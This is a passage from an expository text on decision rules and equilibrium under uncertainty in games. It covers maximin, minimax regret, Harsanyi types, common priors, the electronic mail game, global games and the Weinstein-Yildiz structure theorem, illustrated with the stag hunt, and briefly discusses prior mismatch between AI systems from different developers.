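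Hargreaves Heap and Seven address that kind of opponent with a second game, one without mixing. Each player gets 5 in equilibrium, while two maximin players get 6 each. A player who best responds to a maximin player gets 7, but the maximin player then gets 8. Hargreaves Heap and Seven count this in favor of maximin, since the maximin player does better than the player exploiting it. But this compares two players in the same match, whereas an agent choosing a strategy against a maximin player should compare its own payoffs. It would get 7 by best responding and 6 by also using maximin, so best responding is better. The 8 matters only if the agent can affect what the opponent does by being known as a maximin player.

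Maximin can also do better than equilibrium play when players fail to coordinate on the same equilibrium. In a third game, one equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 4 and 2, and the other gives them 3 and 5. If they choose actions from different equilibria, both get 0. If each player picks an equilibrium at random, both average 1.75, which is less than the 2 each could have guaranteed. When both use their simplest maximin action, they receive 3 and 12.

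Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in some games two maximin players do strictly better than in every equilibrium, and that outside exceptional cases this ranking holds under small changes in the payoffs. Such games exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. None exist when each player has only two actions, so maximin cannot beat every equilibrium of the stag hunt. Across all symmetric three-action games with ranked outcomes, neither maximin nor equilibrium play does better overall.

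Another zero-sum rule, choosing the strategy that keeps the opponent's best payoff as low as possible, has no such successes. Hargreaves Heap and Seven call this rule minimax and show that two players who both follow it never earn more than they would in any equilibrium.

### How unused options change the answer

After a small change in the payoffs, the strategy that either rule chose before remains close to the best by that rule, even if the rule now picks a different one. As in zero-sum games, a strategy's guarantee changes by no more than the largest change in any payoff, and its maximum regret changes by at most twice that amount.

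Adding an option is more disruptive. Suppose a hunter can also offer to help the other catch hares, which pays the helper 3.5 if the other hunts hare and 0 if the other hunts stag. This raises the best available payoff when the other hunts hare to 3.5, so the regret of each original option rises in that case.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Regret for stag | 0 | 3.5 |
| Regret for hare | 1 | 0.5 |
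| Regret for helping | 4 | 0 |

With stag at probability x and hare otherwise, the regrets are 1 − x and 0.5 + 3x. Both equal 7/8 at x = 1/8. Giving helping any probability would increase the larger regret, so the hunter never helps. But having that option lowers its probability of choosing stag from 1/4 to 1/8. If the payoff from helping were 4 instead of 3.5, the hunter would never choose stag.

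Maximin does not have this problem, because a new option for the agent matters only if it raises the guarantee. But a new option for the opponent can change the maximin choice. Ismail takes the version of Aumann and Maschler's game in which maximin guarantees the players payoffs of 3 and 4, and gives both an extra action called "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and the other player gets slightly less than 0 unless they use it too. The trick is then the only maximin strategy, because it guarantees 0 and every other strategy could yield slightly less.

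An opponent would have little reason to use the trick unless it expected the agent to use it too, because it would otherwise receive 0 when its other actions would give it at least 1. Maximin doesn't take the opponent's reasons into account, so a remote threat of a tiny loss can outweigh an expected payoff of 3. The trick would hardly affect a choice made by minimax regret, since an agent that fails to answer it loses almost nothing. A hunter or player with fixed probabilities avoids both problems if it gives the opponent's new action a small enough probability.

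### The set of opponents as an assumption

An agent can avoid absurd worst cases by limiting the opponents it guards against. *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2024) studies this in zero-sum games such as bridge, assuming the agent knows that its opponent uses one of several given strategies. In the paper's example, the opponent has one of five equally likely private types, and the agent wins either 1 or 0. With no model of the opponent, the agent can guarantee an average of 1/2. If it knows the opponent's strategy but not the type, it can win every time.

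The gain comes entirely from narrowing the set of opponents. Removing an opponent from the set can never lower the agent's guarantee, but the guarantee no longer applies if the agent faces that opponent. Choosing the set therefore means making an assumption about the opponent, even though it involves no probabilities.

In the stag hunt, the answer depends on that assumption. Suppose the hunter knows only that the chance of the other hunter choosing stag lies between L and U.

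- Under maximin, only L matters. The hunter chooses stag if L is above 3/4 and hare if it is below.
- Under minimax regret, if 3/4 lies between L and U, the hunter goes for the stag with probability (4U − 3) / (4U − 4L).

Maximin gives hare for both a range from 0.5 to 0.9 and a range from 0.74 to 1, while minimax regret gives stag with probability 0.375 for the first range and 0.96 for the second. If L then rises from 0.74 to 0.76, with the upper end still at 1, the maximin answer jumps from always hare to always stag, but the minimax-regret probability of stag rises only from 0.96 to 1. Minimax regret is more stable here because it counts what the hunter would miss by being cautious.

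### Ruling out implausible opponents

An agent can derive a set from an assumption about how the opponent reasons instead of choosing one by hand. Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, assumes that players do not harm themselves in order to harm others. Under the resulting rule, optimin, a player's value from a possible tacit agreement is the least it could receive if it kept its part and the other player either did the same or switched to something better for itself. An agreement is an optimin point if no alternative would raise one player's value without lowering the other's.

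Ismail illustrates the rule with this game, leaving mixed strategies aside.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100 | 100, 105 | 0, 0 |
| B | 105, 100 | 95, 95 | 0, 210 |
| C | 0, 0 | 210, 0 | 5, 5 |

Every action guarantees 0, so maximin does not favor any of them. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose C, which gives each player 5. If they instead agree to both choose A, the column player could gain by switching to B, but the row player would still get 100. The column player would lose 100 by switching to C, so that switch does not count under optimin. The same holds with the roles reversed, and this agreement is the only optimin point.

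The row player is not guaranteed the 100. If the column player suspects that the row player will choose B to try for 105, its best response is C, which gives it 210. A row player who kept to the agreement would then get 0. Optimin accounts for an opponent who breaks the agreement, but not for one who expects the row player to break it.

In the stag hunt, the optimin point is for both players to hunt stag. In the coordination game where both players earn 1 for matching, both playing left and both playing right are optimin points, so the rule does not select a unique outcome. The players still need to have the same agreement in mind.

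Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed a different way to narrow the set, called iterated regret minimization. The agent finds the actions with the smallest maximum regret, assumes that the opponent will also limit itself to such actions, and recalculates. It repeats this until it can rule out no more actions.

The standard example is the traveler's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. Two travelers each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus $2, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus $2. Each traveler does best by claiming $1 less than the other whenever possible, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

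Considering only definite claims, without randomizing, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A traveler who claims c against someone who claims 100 gets c + 2, when 99 would have earned 101. Its regret is 99 − c. A traveler who claims more than the other can regret it by at most 3. The claims from 96 to 100 therefore have a maximum regret of 3, and every lower claim has more.
2. If both travelers choose from 96 to 100, a claim of 97 has a maximum regret of 2. The other four claims still have a maximum regret of 3, so only 97 remains.

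Two travelers who follow the rule receive 97 each instead of 2. The claim it recommends also changes gradually with the rules of the game. If the bonus and penalty rise to 3, the recommended claim falls to 95, while the equilibrium claim remains 2.

The first step assumes only the range of claims open to the other traveler. The second step assumes that the other traveler has carried out the first, which is a substantial assumption about how they think. That assumption is also incomplete, because a traveler who was sure the other would claim 97 would do better to claim 96.

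### Equilibria with unknown payoffs

Worst-case and regret rules can also deal with doubts about the game itself. Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced robust games in 2006, in which the players know only that the payoffs lie in some uncertainty set U. As Loizou (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players*, sets out the definition, a robust-optimization equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy maximizes

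min over P in U of πᵢ(P; x₋ᵢ, xᵢ)

Here P is a possible table of payoffs, πᵢ is player i's expected payoff, xᵢ is that player's strategy and x₋ᵢ are the others' strategies. Each player prepares for the worst payoffs but takes the others' strategies as given, and it is common knowledge that they all do so.

Suppose the hunters know only that a shared stag is worth between 3.2 and 4.8 to each of them. In the worst case it is worth 3.2, which is still more than a hare, so hunting stag together is an equilibrium, as is hunting hare. If the range starts at 2.9 instead, only hunting hare is an equilibrium. Loizou notes that in an extended version of these games the equilibria "can change dramatically" with the uncertainty set and the players' attitudes to risk.

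Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, use regret instead. A player's type is its private information, such as its tastes, and the players know only which combinations of types are possible. A player's strategy specifies what it would do for each type it might have. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, each type of each player minimizes its maximum regret over the possible types of the others, taking the others' strategies as given. They prove that such an equilibrium exists, possibly in mixed strategies, if the numbers of players, actions and types are finite.

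Even when minimax-regret equilibria exist, they can change once another type of player becomes possible. If only ordinary hunters are possible, the minimax-regret equilibria of the stag hunt are the three Nash equilibria, including the one where both hunt stag. Now suppose that either hunter might value a hare at 5 and therefore always hunt hare. Even if every ordinary hunter went for the stag, an ordinary hunter who did so with probability x would have a regret of 3x against the unusual type and 1 − x against the ordinary one. The larger of these regrets is smallest when x is 1/4, so the hunter would go for the stag only a quarter of the time. But stag is a good choice against an ordinary hunter only if that hunter goes for it more than three quarters of the time, so hunting stag is no longer an equilibrium and everyone hunts hare.

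If the players assigned probabilities to types, the stag equilibrium would survive as long as the chance of meeting the unusual type was no more than 25%. Under minimax regret, the equilibrium fails if the players merely consider that type possible. An agent that treats every conceivable type as possible may therefore lose the benefits of cooperating with the likely ones.

A regret rule can also generate the probabilities the agent lacks. Konczer (2025), in *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty*, defines an equilibrium in which each player maximizes its expected payoff under the prior that makes its own expected regret largest. Konczer proves that every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium.

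In Konczer's example, one general must defend either a hill route or a valley route, and another must attack through one of them. A storm would destroy any army attacking through the hills, and neither general knows anything about the weather. In equilibrium, the defender acts as if the chance of calm weather were about 71%, and the attacker as if it were about 41%. They have the same information about the weather, so the difference comes entirely from what each stands to lose.

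## Writing down a prior over possible opponents

Under minimax regret, one unusual type of hunter can upset the stag equilibrium, however unlikely that type is. An agent can avoid this by giving each possible opponent a probability. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives them before it has any evidence about the particular opponent it faces.

A prior over the opponent's tastes is easy to write down, but the opponent's choice also depends on its beliefs, some of which are about the agent.

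### Beliefs about beliefs

Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) illustrates the problem with two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on its belief about its rival's costs, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. But the rival's price depends on its own belief about the first firm's costs, so the first firm also needs a belief about that belief. The rival likewise needs a belief about the first firm's belief, so the first firm needs a belief about that too, and the sequence never ends.

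The first-order expectation is a probability distribution over payoffs, the second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and so on. Robert Aumann had already shown that this hierarchy could be handled mathematically, but Harsanyi thought any theory built on it would be "extremely complicated and cumbersome". He thought this regress was why game theorists had studied almost only games whose rules and payoffs all the players know.

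### Types and a move by nature

Harsanyi's solution was to replace the original game with a larger one that has no regress. The construction goes as follows:

1. Turn every doubt about the game into a doubt about payoffs. For example, if a player is unsure whether the opponent has a certain action, the model includes the action but gives it a terrible payoff in the cases where the opponent lacks it.
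2. Collect everything a player privately knows into its type. The type determines the player's payoffs and its beliefs about the other players' types.
3. Add an opening move in which nature draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the distribution, which economists now call the common prior.
4. Derive each player's beliefs from the common prior. A player of type t₁ gives the opponent's type t₂ the probability p(t₂ | t₁) = p(t₁, t₂) / p(t₁).
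5. Define a strategy as a rule that specifies an action for each type the player might have, and look for a Nash equilibrium of the larger game.

The players now know all the rules, including the odds of nature's draw, and lack only its result. Similarly, poker players know the rules and the odds of the deal, but not each other's cards.

An equilibrium of the larger game is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, the strategies s₁ and s₂ form one if, for every type t₁ of the first player that has positive probability and every alternative action a,

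Σ p(t₂ | t₁) u₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂); t₁, t₂) ≥ Σ p(t₂ | t₁) u₁(a, s₂(t₂); t₁, t₂)

where the sums run over the second player's types, and the same holds with the players' roles reversed. Every type does as well as it can, given its beliefs about the opponent's type and the action that each of those types would take.

A small table of types can replace the whole regress. Suppose two hunters come from a population where some people have the ordinary stag-hunt payoffs, others always prefer hare, and similar people tend to hunt together.

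| | Second hunter is ordinary | Second hunter prefers hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter is ordinary | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| First hunter prefers hare | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An ordinary hunter puts the chance that the other is ordinary at 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. A hunter who prefers hare puts it at 50%. An ordinary hunter therefore thinks there is an 87.5% chance that the other hunter's estimate is 87.5%, and a 12.5% chance that it is 50%. The same four numbers determine every higher level of belief.

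### A type for every hierarchy of beliefs

A type space consists of a set of types for each player and, for each type, a probability distribution over the other players' types and anything else the players are unsure of. Harsanyi's paper left open whether such spaces could represent all the beliefs a player might have. In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, which contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs.

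A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree. Each level after the first covers everything the level below covers, plus the opponent's beliefs at that lower level. If a hunter's second-order belief implies an 80% chance that the other hunter is ordinary, the first-order belief must also give 80%.

The levels overlap because a player needs to know which beliefs go with which actions. Suppose a hunter thinks that half of its possible opponents will hunt stag. It also thinks that half are sure the hunter will hunt stag, and the rest are sure it will hunt hare. The opponents are all rational if each hunts the animal it expects the hunter to hunt, and none are if each hunts the other animal.

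Mertens and Zamir's result means that an agent loses nothing by describing its opponents as types. However, the universal type space only lists possible beliefs, and the agent still has to decide how likely they are. In practice, people use small type spaces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing one assumes that the players take for granted that no other beliefs are possible. In the table above, for instance, no hunter considers that the other might put the chance at 60%. Leaving out even remote possibilities such as this can change the answer.

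### Why a prior over types does not settle the action

Now suppose that each hunter, independently of the other, has the ordinary payoffs with probability 0.8 and otherwise always prefers hare. Both hunters know this. The second type always hunts hare, so we only need to determine what ordinary hunters do.

| What other ordinary hunters do | Expected payoff from stag | Payoff from hare |
|---|---|---|
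| Go for the stag | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 3 |
| Hunt hare | 0 | 3 |

If all ordinary hunters go for the stag, each does best by going for it too, since the expected payoff is 3.2, compared with 3 for hunting hare. If they all hunt hare, each does best by hunting hare. Both are Bayesian Nash equilibria, and there is a third in which ordinary hunters go for the stag 93.75% of the time. The game has the same number of equilibria without the prior.

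A type describes a player's private facts but does not specify which strategy the player chooses. Nature's draw determines what a hunter wants and what it believes about the other's tastes. The analysis is supposed to determine what an ordinary hunter does, but here it allows more than one answer. Harsanyi acknowledged that replacing the original game with the larger one was "only a partial answer to our analytical problem", because the larger game still needed a solution.

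A prior over types can settle the action if it gives enough weight to opponents whose behavior can be predicted from their payoffs alone. If the chance of an ordinary hunter were 0.7, and the hunters who prefer hare acted on that preference, stag would be worth at most 2.8, even if every ordinary hunter chose stag. Hare would then be the better choice for any belief about ordinary hunters.

If the other player is an ordinary hunter with probability 0.8, the agent has to estimate what share of ordinary hunters will go for the stag. Harsanyi's formalism allows this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, limiting probabilities to payoffs and beliefs about payoffs is only a convention. An agent could divide the ordinary hunters into those who go for the stag, with probability 0.78, and those who hunt hare, with probability 0.02. Stag would then be worth 3.12, and the choice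 would be clear. But the agent cannot get the 0.78 from facts about tastes, and game theorists disagree about where it should come from.

### The dispute over beliefs about strategies

One view is that the probability assigned to a possible opponent comes from the agent's own judgment, like any other probability. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) applied the subjective theory of probability to games. In that theory, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and the only requirement is that it be consistent with the person's other degrees of belief.

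In this approach, a player forms a belief about the opponent's action and chooses a best response. Many of game theory's usual distinctions then seem unimportant, including the one between zero-sum and other games. In matching pennies, a player who wins by matching and thinks the opponent has a 60% chance of showing heads will show heads, for an expected payoff of 0.2. The player doesn't need the minimax strategy unless it worries that its estimate is wrong.

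In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi replied that this discards important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

The earlier game shows how this information can help. Top gives the row player −100 if the column player chooses right, a dominated action, and 10 otherwise. Bottom always gives 9. A row player who guesses that there is a 5% chance of right expects only 4.5 from top and chooses bottom. A row player who knows that the column player is rational can choose top and get 10.

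Robert Stalnaker's 1996 statement of the subjective view allows for Harsanyi's information. He denied that games call for a special concept of rationality, but he held that other agents' payoffs, together with beliefs about how rational those agents are, help to predict what they will do. A row player who follows Stalnaker can therefore put a very low probability on right because the column player has no reason to choose it. This answers Harsanyi's objection in this game while still letting the row player doubt that the column player is rational.

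The same evidence does not help in the stag hunt, because both actions are rationalizable. An action is rationalizable if it is optimal for some belief compatible with common belief in rationality. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out in 1984 which actions meet this condition. In two-player games, these are exactly the actions that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions, and neither action in the stag hunt is strictly dominated.

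To get from rationality to equilibrium, players need to know more about each other. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) call a player's belief about what the other will do its conjecture. They prove that in a two-player game the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. Suppose the first of two hunters thinks there is a 90% chance that the second will go for the stag, but the second thinks there is only a 50% chance that the first will. The first goes for the stag and the second hunts hare, and both are rational. If the first had known the second's conjecture, it would have expected hare.

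With a subjective prior, the agent always has a best response, and usually only one. But in the stag hunt, either action can be the best response, depending on the probability the agent must itself assign to the opponent hunting stag. Harsanyi's approach gives good reasons to exclude some probabilities. Excluding all but one in the stag hunt requires either knowledge of the opponent's conjecture, which an agent facing a stranger does not have, or a further theory about which equilibrium rational players would choose.

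### What rational players can expect

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, tried to reconcile the two views. He accepted that a player can assign probabilities to everything, including other players' strategies. He then showed that if the players have a common prior over all of this and their rationality is common knowledge, they will play a correlated equilibrium, a generalization of Nash equilibrium in which the players' actions can depend on related pieces of information.

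A version of the game of chicken provides an example. Two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge, and each can wait or go.

| | Wait | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A signal could pick one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tell each driver only its own move. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to be waiting or going. Waiting is worth 4 on average and going is worth 3.5, so it waits. A driver told to go knows that the other is waiting, and gets 7 by going but only 6 by waiting. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. The drivers' types can replace the signal if they carry the same information.

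Two decades later, Aumann and Dreze used this idea in *Rational Expectations in Games* (2008) to ask what a player should expect from a game, without assuming equilibrium. They argue that a player's beliefs depend on the game's real-life context as well as its payoffs, and they call a game together with such beliefs a game situation. A rational expectation is the payoff a player expects in some game situation with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality. The player should choose whatever is best given its beliefs in that situation.

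In two-player zero-sum games, the only rational expectation is the value of the game. Other games can have many rational expectations. *Towards a Characterization of Rational Expectations* (Arieli, 2008) proves that for a large class of games they form an interval from the player's maximin value to its highest possible payoff. In the bridge game, a driver can rationally expect any payoff from 2 to 7.

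Let q be the driver's estimate of the chance that the other will wait. The expected payoff is 2 + 4q for waiting and 7q for going. A driver who is certain that the other will go waits and expects 2, and one who is certain that the other will wait goes and expects 7. As q rises from 0 to 1, the higher of the two payoffs takes every value from 2 to 7. A common prior does not rule out any of these estimates, since a driver with an unusual estimate can be a rare type.

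Aumann and Dreze find the full set of rational expectations by listing each of the player's actions twice and working out the correlated equilibria of this doubled game. The second copy is needed because two types may choose the same action for different reasons. For example, a driver who thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go may wait and expect a payoff of 4, while a driver who is sure the other will go may also wait but expect only 2.

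In the stag hunt, the rational expectations range from 3 to 4. The common prior below supports an expectation of 3.2, even though everyone has ordinary tastes and the types differ only in their beliefs and plans.

| | Second hunter plans stag | Second hunter plans hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter plans stag | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First hunter plans hare | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A hunter who plans to hunt stag thinks there is an 80% chance that the other hunter plans the same, and expects a payoff of 3.2. A hunter who plans to hunt hare thinks that chance is 20%, so hunting stag would have an expected payoff of only 0.8. Both are right to carry out their plans. Other common priors support any estimate from 0 to 1, so sharing a prior does not determine what probability a hunter should assign to the other hunting stag.

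The set of rational expectations can also have gaps. Arieli describes a game in which one player has three actions and can rationally expect either 0 or any value from 1/2 to 2.

*Weakly rational expectations* (Hellman, 2013) shows that these results hold without common knowledge of rationality. It is enough for the players to be rational in the situations that have positive probability under a weaker kind of shared distribution, which must fit their beliefs about actions but not all their other beliefs. The rational expectations are the same as before, and in two-player zero-sum games the only rational expectation is still the value of the game.

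### Why separately built agents may not share a prior

The usual defense of the common prior is that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so any disagreement must come from differences in what they have learned. The subjective theory of probability does not support this, because it allows two people with identical information to start from different priors. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls Aumann's defense of the assumption "purely formal".

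The defense also requires a moment before the agents had any private information. Harsanyi conceded that his main model was unrealistic in this respect, since it implies that each player exists for a while without knowing its own type. He offered another interpretation in which a lottery picks the players from populations with known proportions of each type. This works well if both players have seen reliable statistics about those populations, but strangers often have none or have different ones.

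Some sets of beliefs do not fit any common prior. Suppose the first hunter thinks there is an 80% chance that the second is ordinary, whatever the first hunter's own tastes. The second hunter also thinks there is an 80% chance that the first is ordinary if the second is ordinary, but only a 50% chance if the second prefers hare. No single distribution can match both hunters' beliefs, because the first hunter's imply that their tastes are independent and the second's imply that they are related.

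Results by Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg, which Hellman cites, connect this kind of disagreement to betting. Roughly, a common prior exists when no bet exists from which every player, whatever their type, expects to gain. The two hunters here can find such a bet. The table shows what the second hunter pays the first once their tastes are revealed. Negative numbers are payments from the first hunter to the second.

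| | Second is ordinary | Second prefers hare |
|---|---|---|
| First is ordinary | −1 | 6 |
| First prefers hare | 3 | −9 |

The first hunter expects to gain 0.4 if it is ordinary and 0.6 if it prefers hare. The second expects to gain 0.2 if it is ordinary and 1.5 if it prefers hare. They can't both be right, because whatever one wins the other loses.

Hellman also notes that small changes in beliefs are enough to rule out a common prior. If the second hunter's probability were 80% instead of 50%, the hunters' beliefs would fit a common prior, but at 79% they would not. Agents that form their beliefs separately would fit one only by coincidence.

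An agent can still look for equilibria without a common prior. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that each type could be treated as a separate player with its own beliefs, and this works even when the beliefs are inconsistent. In the example, ordinary hunters put the chance of meeting another ordinary hunter at 80%, so going for the stag remains an equilibrium for them. The different beliefs of the hunters who prefer hare do not affect what those hunters do. However, each agent now needs to know the other's prior as well as its own.

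In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) argues that AI systems from different developers will not have this knowledge by default. Many priors may be reasonable, and a system's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of a neural network. Experience may not remove the differences between systems' priors, because other agents' private information is especially hard to learn from observation. Clifton adds that the systems might not even model their interaction as the same game.

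In Clifton's main example, one agent threatens another to get resources, and the target does not know whether the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The target gives in if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 20%, and an agent that can commit does so only if it expects the target to give in.

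If both agents use a prior of 30%, the target gives in. If both use 10%, the threatener foresees a refusal and doesn't commit. Nobody carries out a threat in either case. But suppose the target's prior is 10% and the threatener thinks it is 30%. The threatener commits, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their systems will form a shared prior in high-stakes encounters. The developers could choose a measure of how well a probability fits the data both systems have observed, and have both systems adopt the probability that fits best. Averaging the probabilities that the systems report would be unreliable, because the target of a threat would gain by understating how credible it finds the threat. Under this approach, a system would share a prior only with opponents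 whose developers had joined the agreement.

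## Checking how the answer depends on beliefs about beliefs

A small table of types fixes the players' beliefs about each other at every level. Nobody can observe more than a few of these levels, so a modeler has to hope that the higher levels make little difference. Ariel Rubinstein published an example in 1989 in which the higher levels determine the answer.

### The electronic mail game

The example uses the payoffs of the stag hunt, but there is a 50% chance that the forest contains a stag. If it does, the usual payoffs apply. If not, a hunter who goes for the stag gets 0. Only the first hunter can see whether there is a stag. If there is, the first hunter's computer automatically sends the second a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, but each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The hunters then choose separately.

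If there is a stag, the computers send 100 messages on average. Both hunters then usually know about the stag, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. If the stag were common knowledge, going for it together would be an equilibrium. Here it is not:

1. If there is no stag, the first hunter hunts hare.
2. Suppose the second hunter has received nothing. Either there is no stag or the first message went missing, and the chance of a stag is only about 1%. Going for it is worth at most 0.04, so the second hunter hunts hare.
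3. Suppose the first hunter saw a stag but received no confirmation. Either its message went missing (a 1% chance) or the confirmation did (a 0.99% chance). The first hunter therefore thinks there is a 50.3% chance that the second received nothing and will hunt hare. Stag is worth at most 4 × 0.497 = 1.99, so the first hunter also hunts hare.
4. Suppose the second hunter received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. It thinks there is a 50.3% chance that its confirmation went missing, which would put the first hunter in the position described in step 3. The second hunter hunts hare too.

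The same argument applies after any number of messages. A more reliable connection doesn't help, because if each message is lost with probability ε, the sender of the last message puts the chance that it was lost at 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than half.

### A little noise about the payoffs

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) found a similar effect when players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In a global game, chance selects the payoffs from a class of games and each player observes them with some noise. For games with two players and two actions each, they showed that as the noise vanishes, repeated deletion of dominated strategies leads the players to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium where each player's action is the best response if the other player is equally likely to choose either action. At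 those odds, stag is worth 2 on average and hare 3, so hare is risk-dominant, even though both hunters would earn more by hunting stag together.

The argument is easiest to follow in an investment example from *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), relabeled here as the stag hunt. Let h be the value of a hare to both hunters, with any value equally likely beforehand. Each hunter sees a reading equal to h plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A hunter whose reading is x expects a hare to be worth x and thinks the other hunter's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower than x.

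1. A hunter with a reading above 4 hunts hare whatever the other does, and a hunter with a reading below 0 goes for the stag.
2. A hunter with a reading of 3.9 thinks there is a 24% chance that the other's reading is above 4. Stag is therefore worth at most 3.04, and this hunter chooses hare. The same reasoning covers all readings above about 3.78. At the other end, it makes stag the only choice for readings below 0.22.
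3. The next round moves these cutoffs to 3.60 and 0.40.

The cutoffs keep moving toward each other until they meet at a reading that leaves a hunter indifferent. If everyone switches at that reading, a hunter who gets it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will go for the stag. Stag is then worth 2, so the cutoffs meet at 2. By the eighth round, the upper cutoff has fallen to 2.99, so a hunter with a reading of 3 hunts hare. With a tenth of the noise, the cutoffs still meet at 2, but it takes more than 60 rounds to settle what a hunter with a reading of 3 does.

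Global games therefore seem to supply the probability that the stag hunt lacks. A hunter can skip the rounds of reasoning and act as if there were a 50% chance that the other hunter will choose stag. Morris and Shin suggest that this reconciles Harsanyi with Kadane and Larkey, since a player who starts from a simple subjective belief makes the same choice as one who reasons through every level.

However, that number depends on where the noise comes from. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, describe an example in which the players also see a public signal. In the stag hunt, suppose a public report values hares at 1, while the hunters' private readings are far more precise. If the two kinds of noise shrink in a particular proportion, hunters go for the stag at every reading below about 3.44, including 3.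 A hunter with a reading of 3.44 almost ignores the report when estimating what a hare is worth. But the report slightly lowers the reading that hunter expects the other to have, and because the private errors are tiny, this makes it 86% likely that the other's reading is lower.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to games with many players and actions where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. They also found that the surviving outcome may depend on fine details of the noise.

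### The structure theorem

In 2007, Weinstein and Yildiz proved that if an action is rationalizable for a player, an arbitrarily small change in the player's hierarchy of beliefs can make it the only rationalizable action. This result is not limited to coordination games.

The formal statement concerns games with finitely many players and actions. θ stands for the unknown facts that determine payoffs, and S∞[t] is the set of rationalizable action combinations when the players' types are t.

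- **Richness condition:** For every player i and action aᵢ, some possible θ makes aᵢ strictly dominant. That is, uᵢ(θ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(θ, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) for every other action aᵢ′ and all actions a₋ᵢ of the other players.
- **Theorem:** Take any types t from a finite type space and any a in S∞[t]. Under the richness condition, there is a sequence of finite types t(1), t(2), … that converges to t, with S∞[t(m)] = {a} for every m.

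Convergence means that for each k, the kth-order beliefs of the types in the sequence approach those of t. Two types therefore count as close if their beliefs almost agree up to some high order, however much they differ at higher orders.

A chain of types shows how this works for stag. Suppose some stags are tame, so a hunter can catch one alone and gain 6 whatever the other hunter does.

- Type 0 believes that the stag is tame and goes for it.
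- Type 1 knows that the stag is an ordinary one but is sure that the other hunter is type 0. It expects the other to go for the stag, so it does too.
- Type 2 knows that the stag is ordinary but is sure that the other hunter is type 1, so it also goes for the stag.

We can make the chain as long as we like. Type 50's beliefs match common knowledge of the ordinary payoffs through 50 levels, yet stag is its only rationalizable action. If type 0 instead believes that there is no stag, every type in the chain hunts hare.

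The hunters in this chain are wrong about each other, but Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the theorem also holds with a common prior. To illustrate this with the e-mail game, suppose that the alternative to an ordinary stag is now a tame one and that messages go missing 70% of the time. A second hunter who hears nothing thinks there is a 58.8% chance that the stag is tame, so going for it is worth at least 3.53. A first hunter who sees an ordinary stag and gets no confirmation thinks there is a 76.9% chance that their message went missing. Since a second hunter who hears nothing goes for the stag, going for it is worth at least 3.08 to the first. The pattern continues, so every hunter goes for the stag. After enough messages, the hunters' beliefs in the two versions match each other, and those under common knowledge, on as many levels as we like. But the only rationalizable action is hare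 in the original version and stag in the new one.

Weinstein and Yildiz also prove that types with a single rationalizable action exist arbitrarily close to every type, and that small enough changes to those types do not change that action. In this sense the stag hunt's two answers are a special case, and a more complete description of the hunters' beliefs would usually leave only one answer. But someone who knows only finitely many levels of those beliefs, with some error, cannot tell which one.

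This undermines refinements, which are rules for choosing among equilibria by discarding some of them. One refinement keeps the equilibrium that is best for both hunters and predicts stag, while another, risk dominance, predicts hare. Where only one action is rationalizable, every refinement has to select it. A modeler who predicts stag under common knowledge must therefore predict hare for some hunters with nearly identical beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a refinement's prediction holds under all such small changes in beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable strategy, in which case the modeler didn't need the refinement. *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2013) extends this result to infinitely repeated games.

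### Stricter measures of closeness

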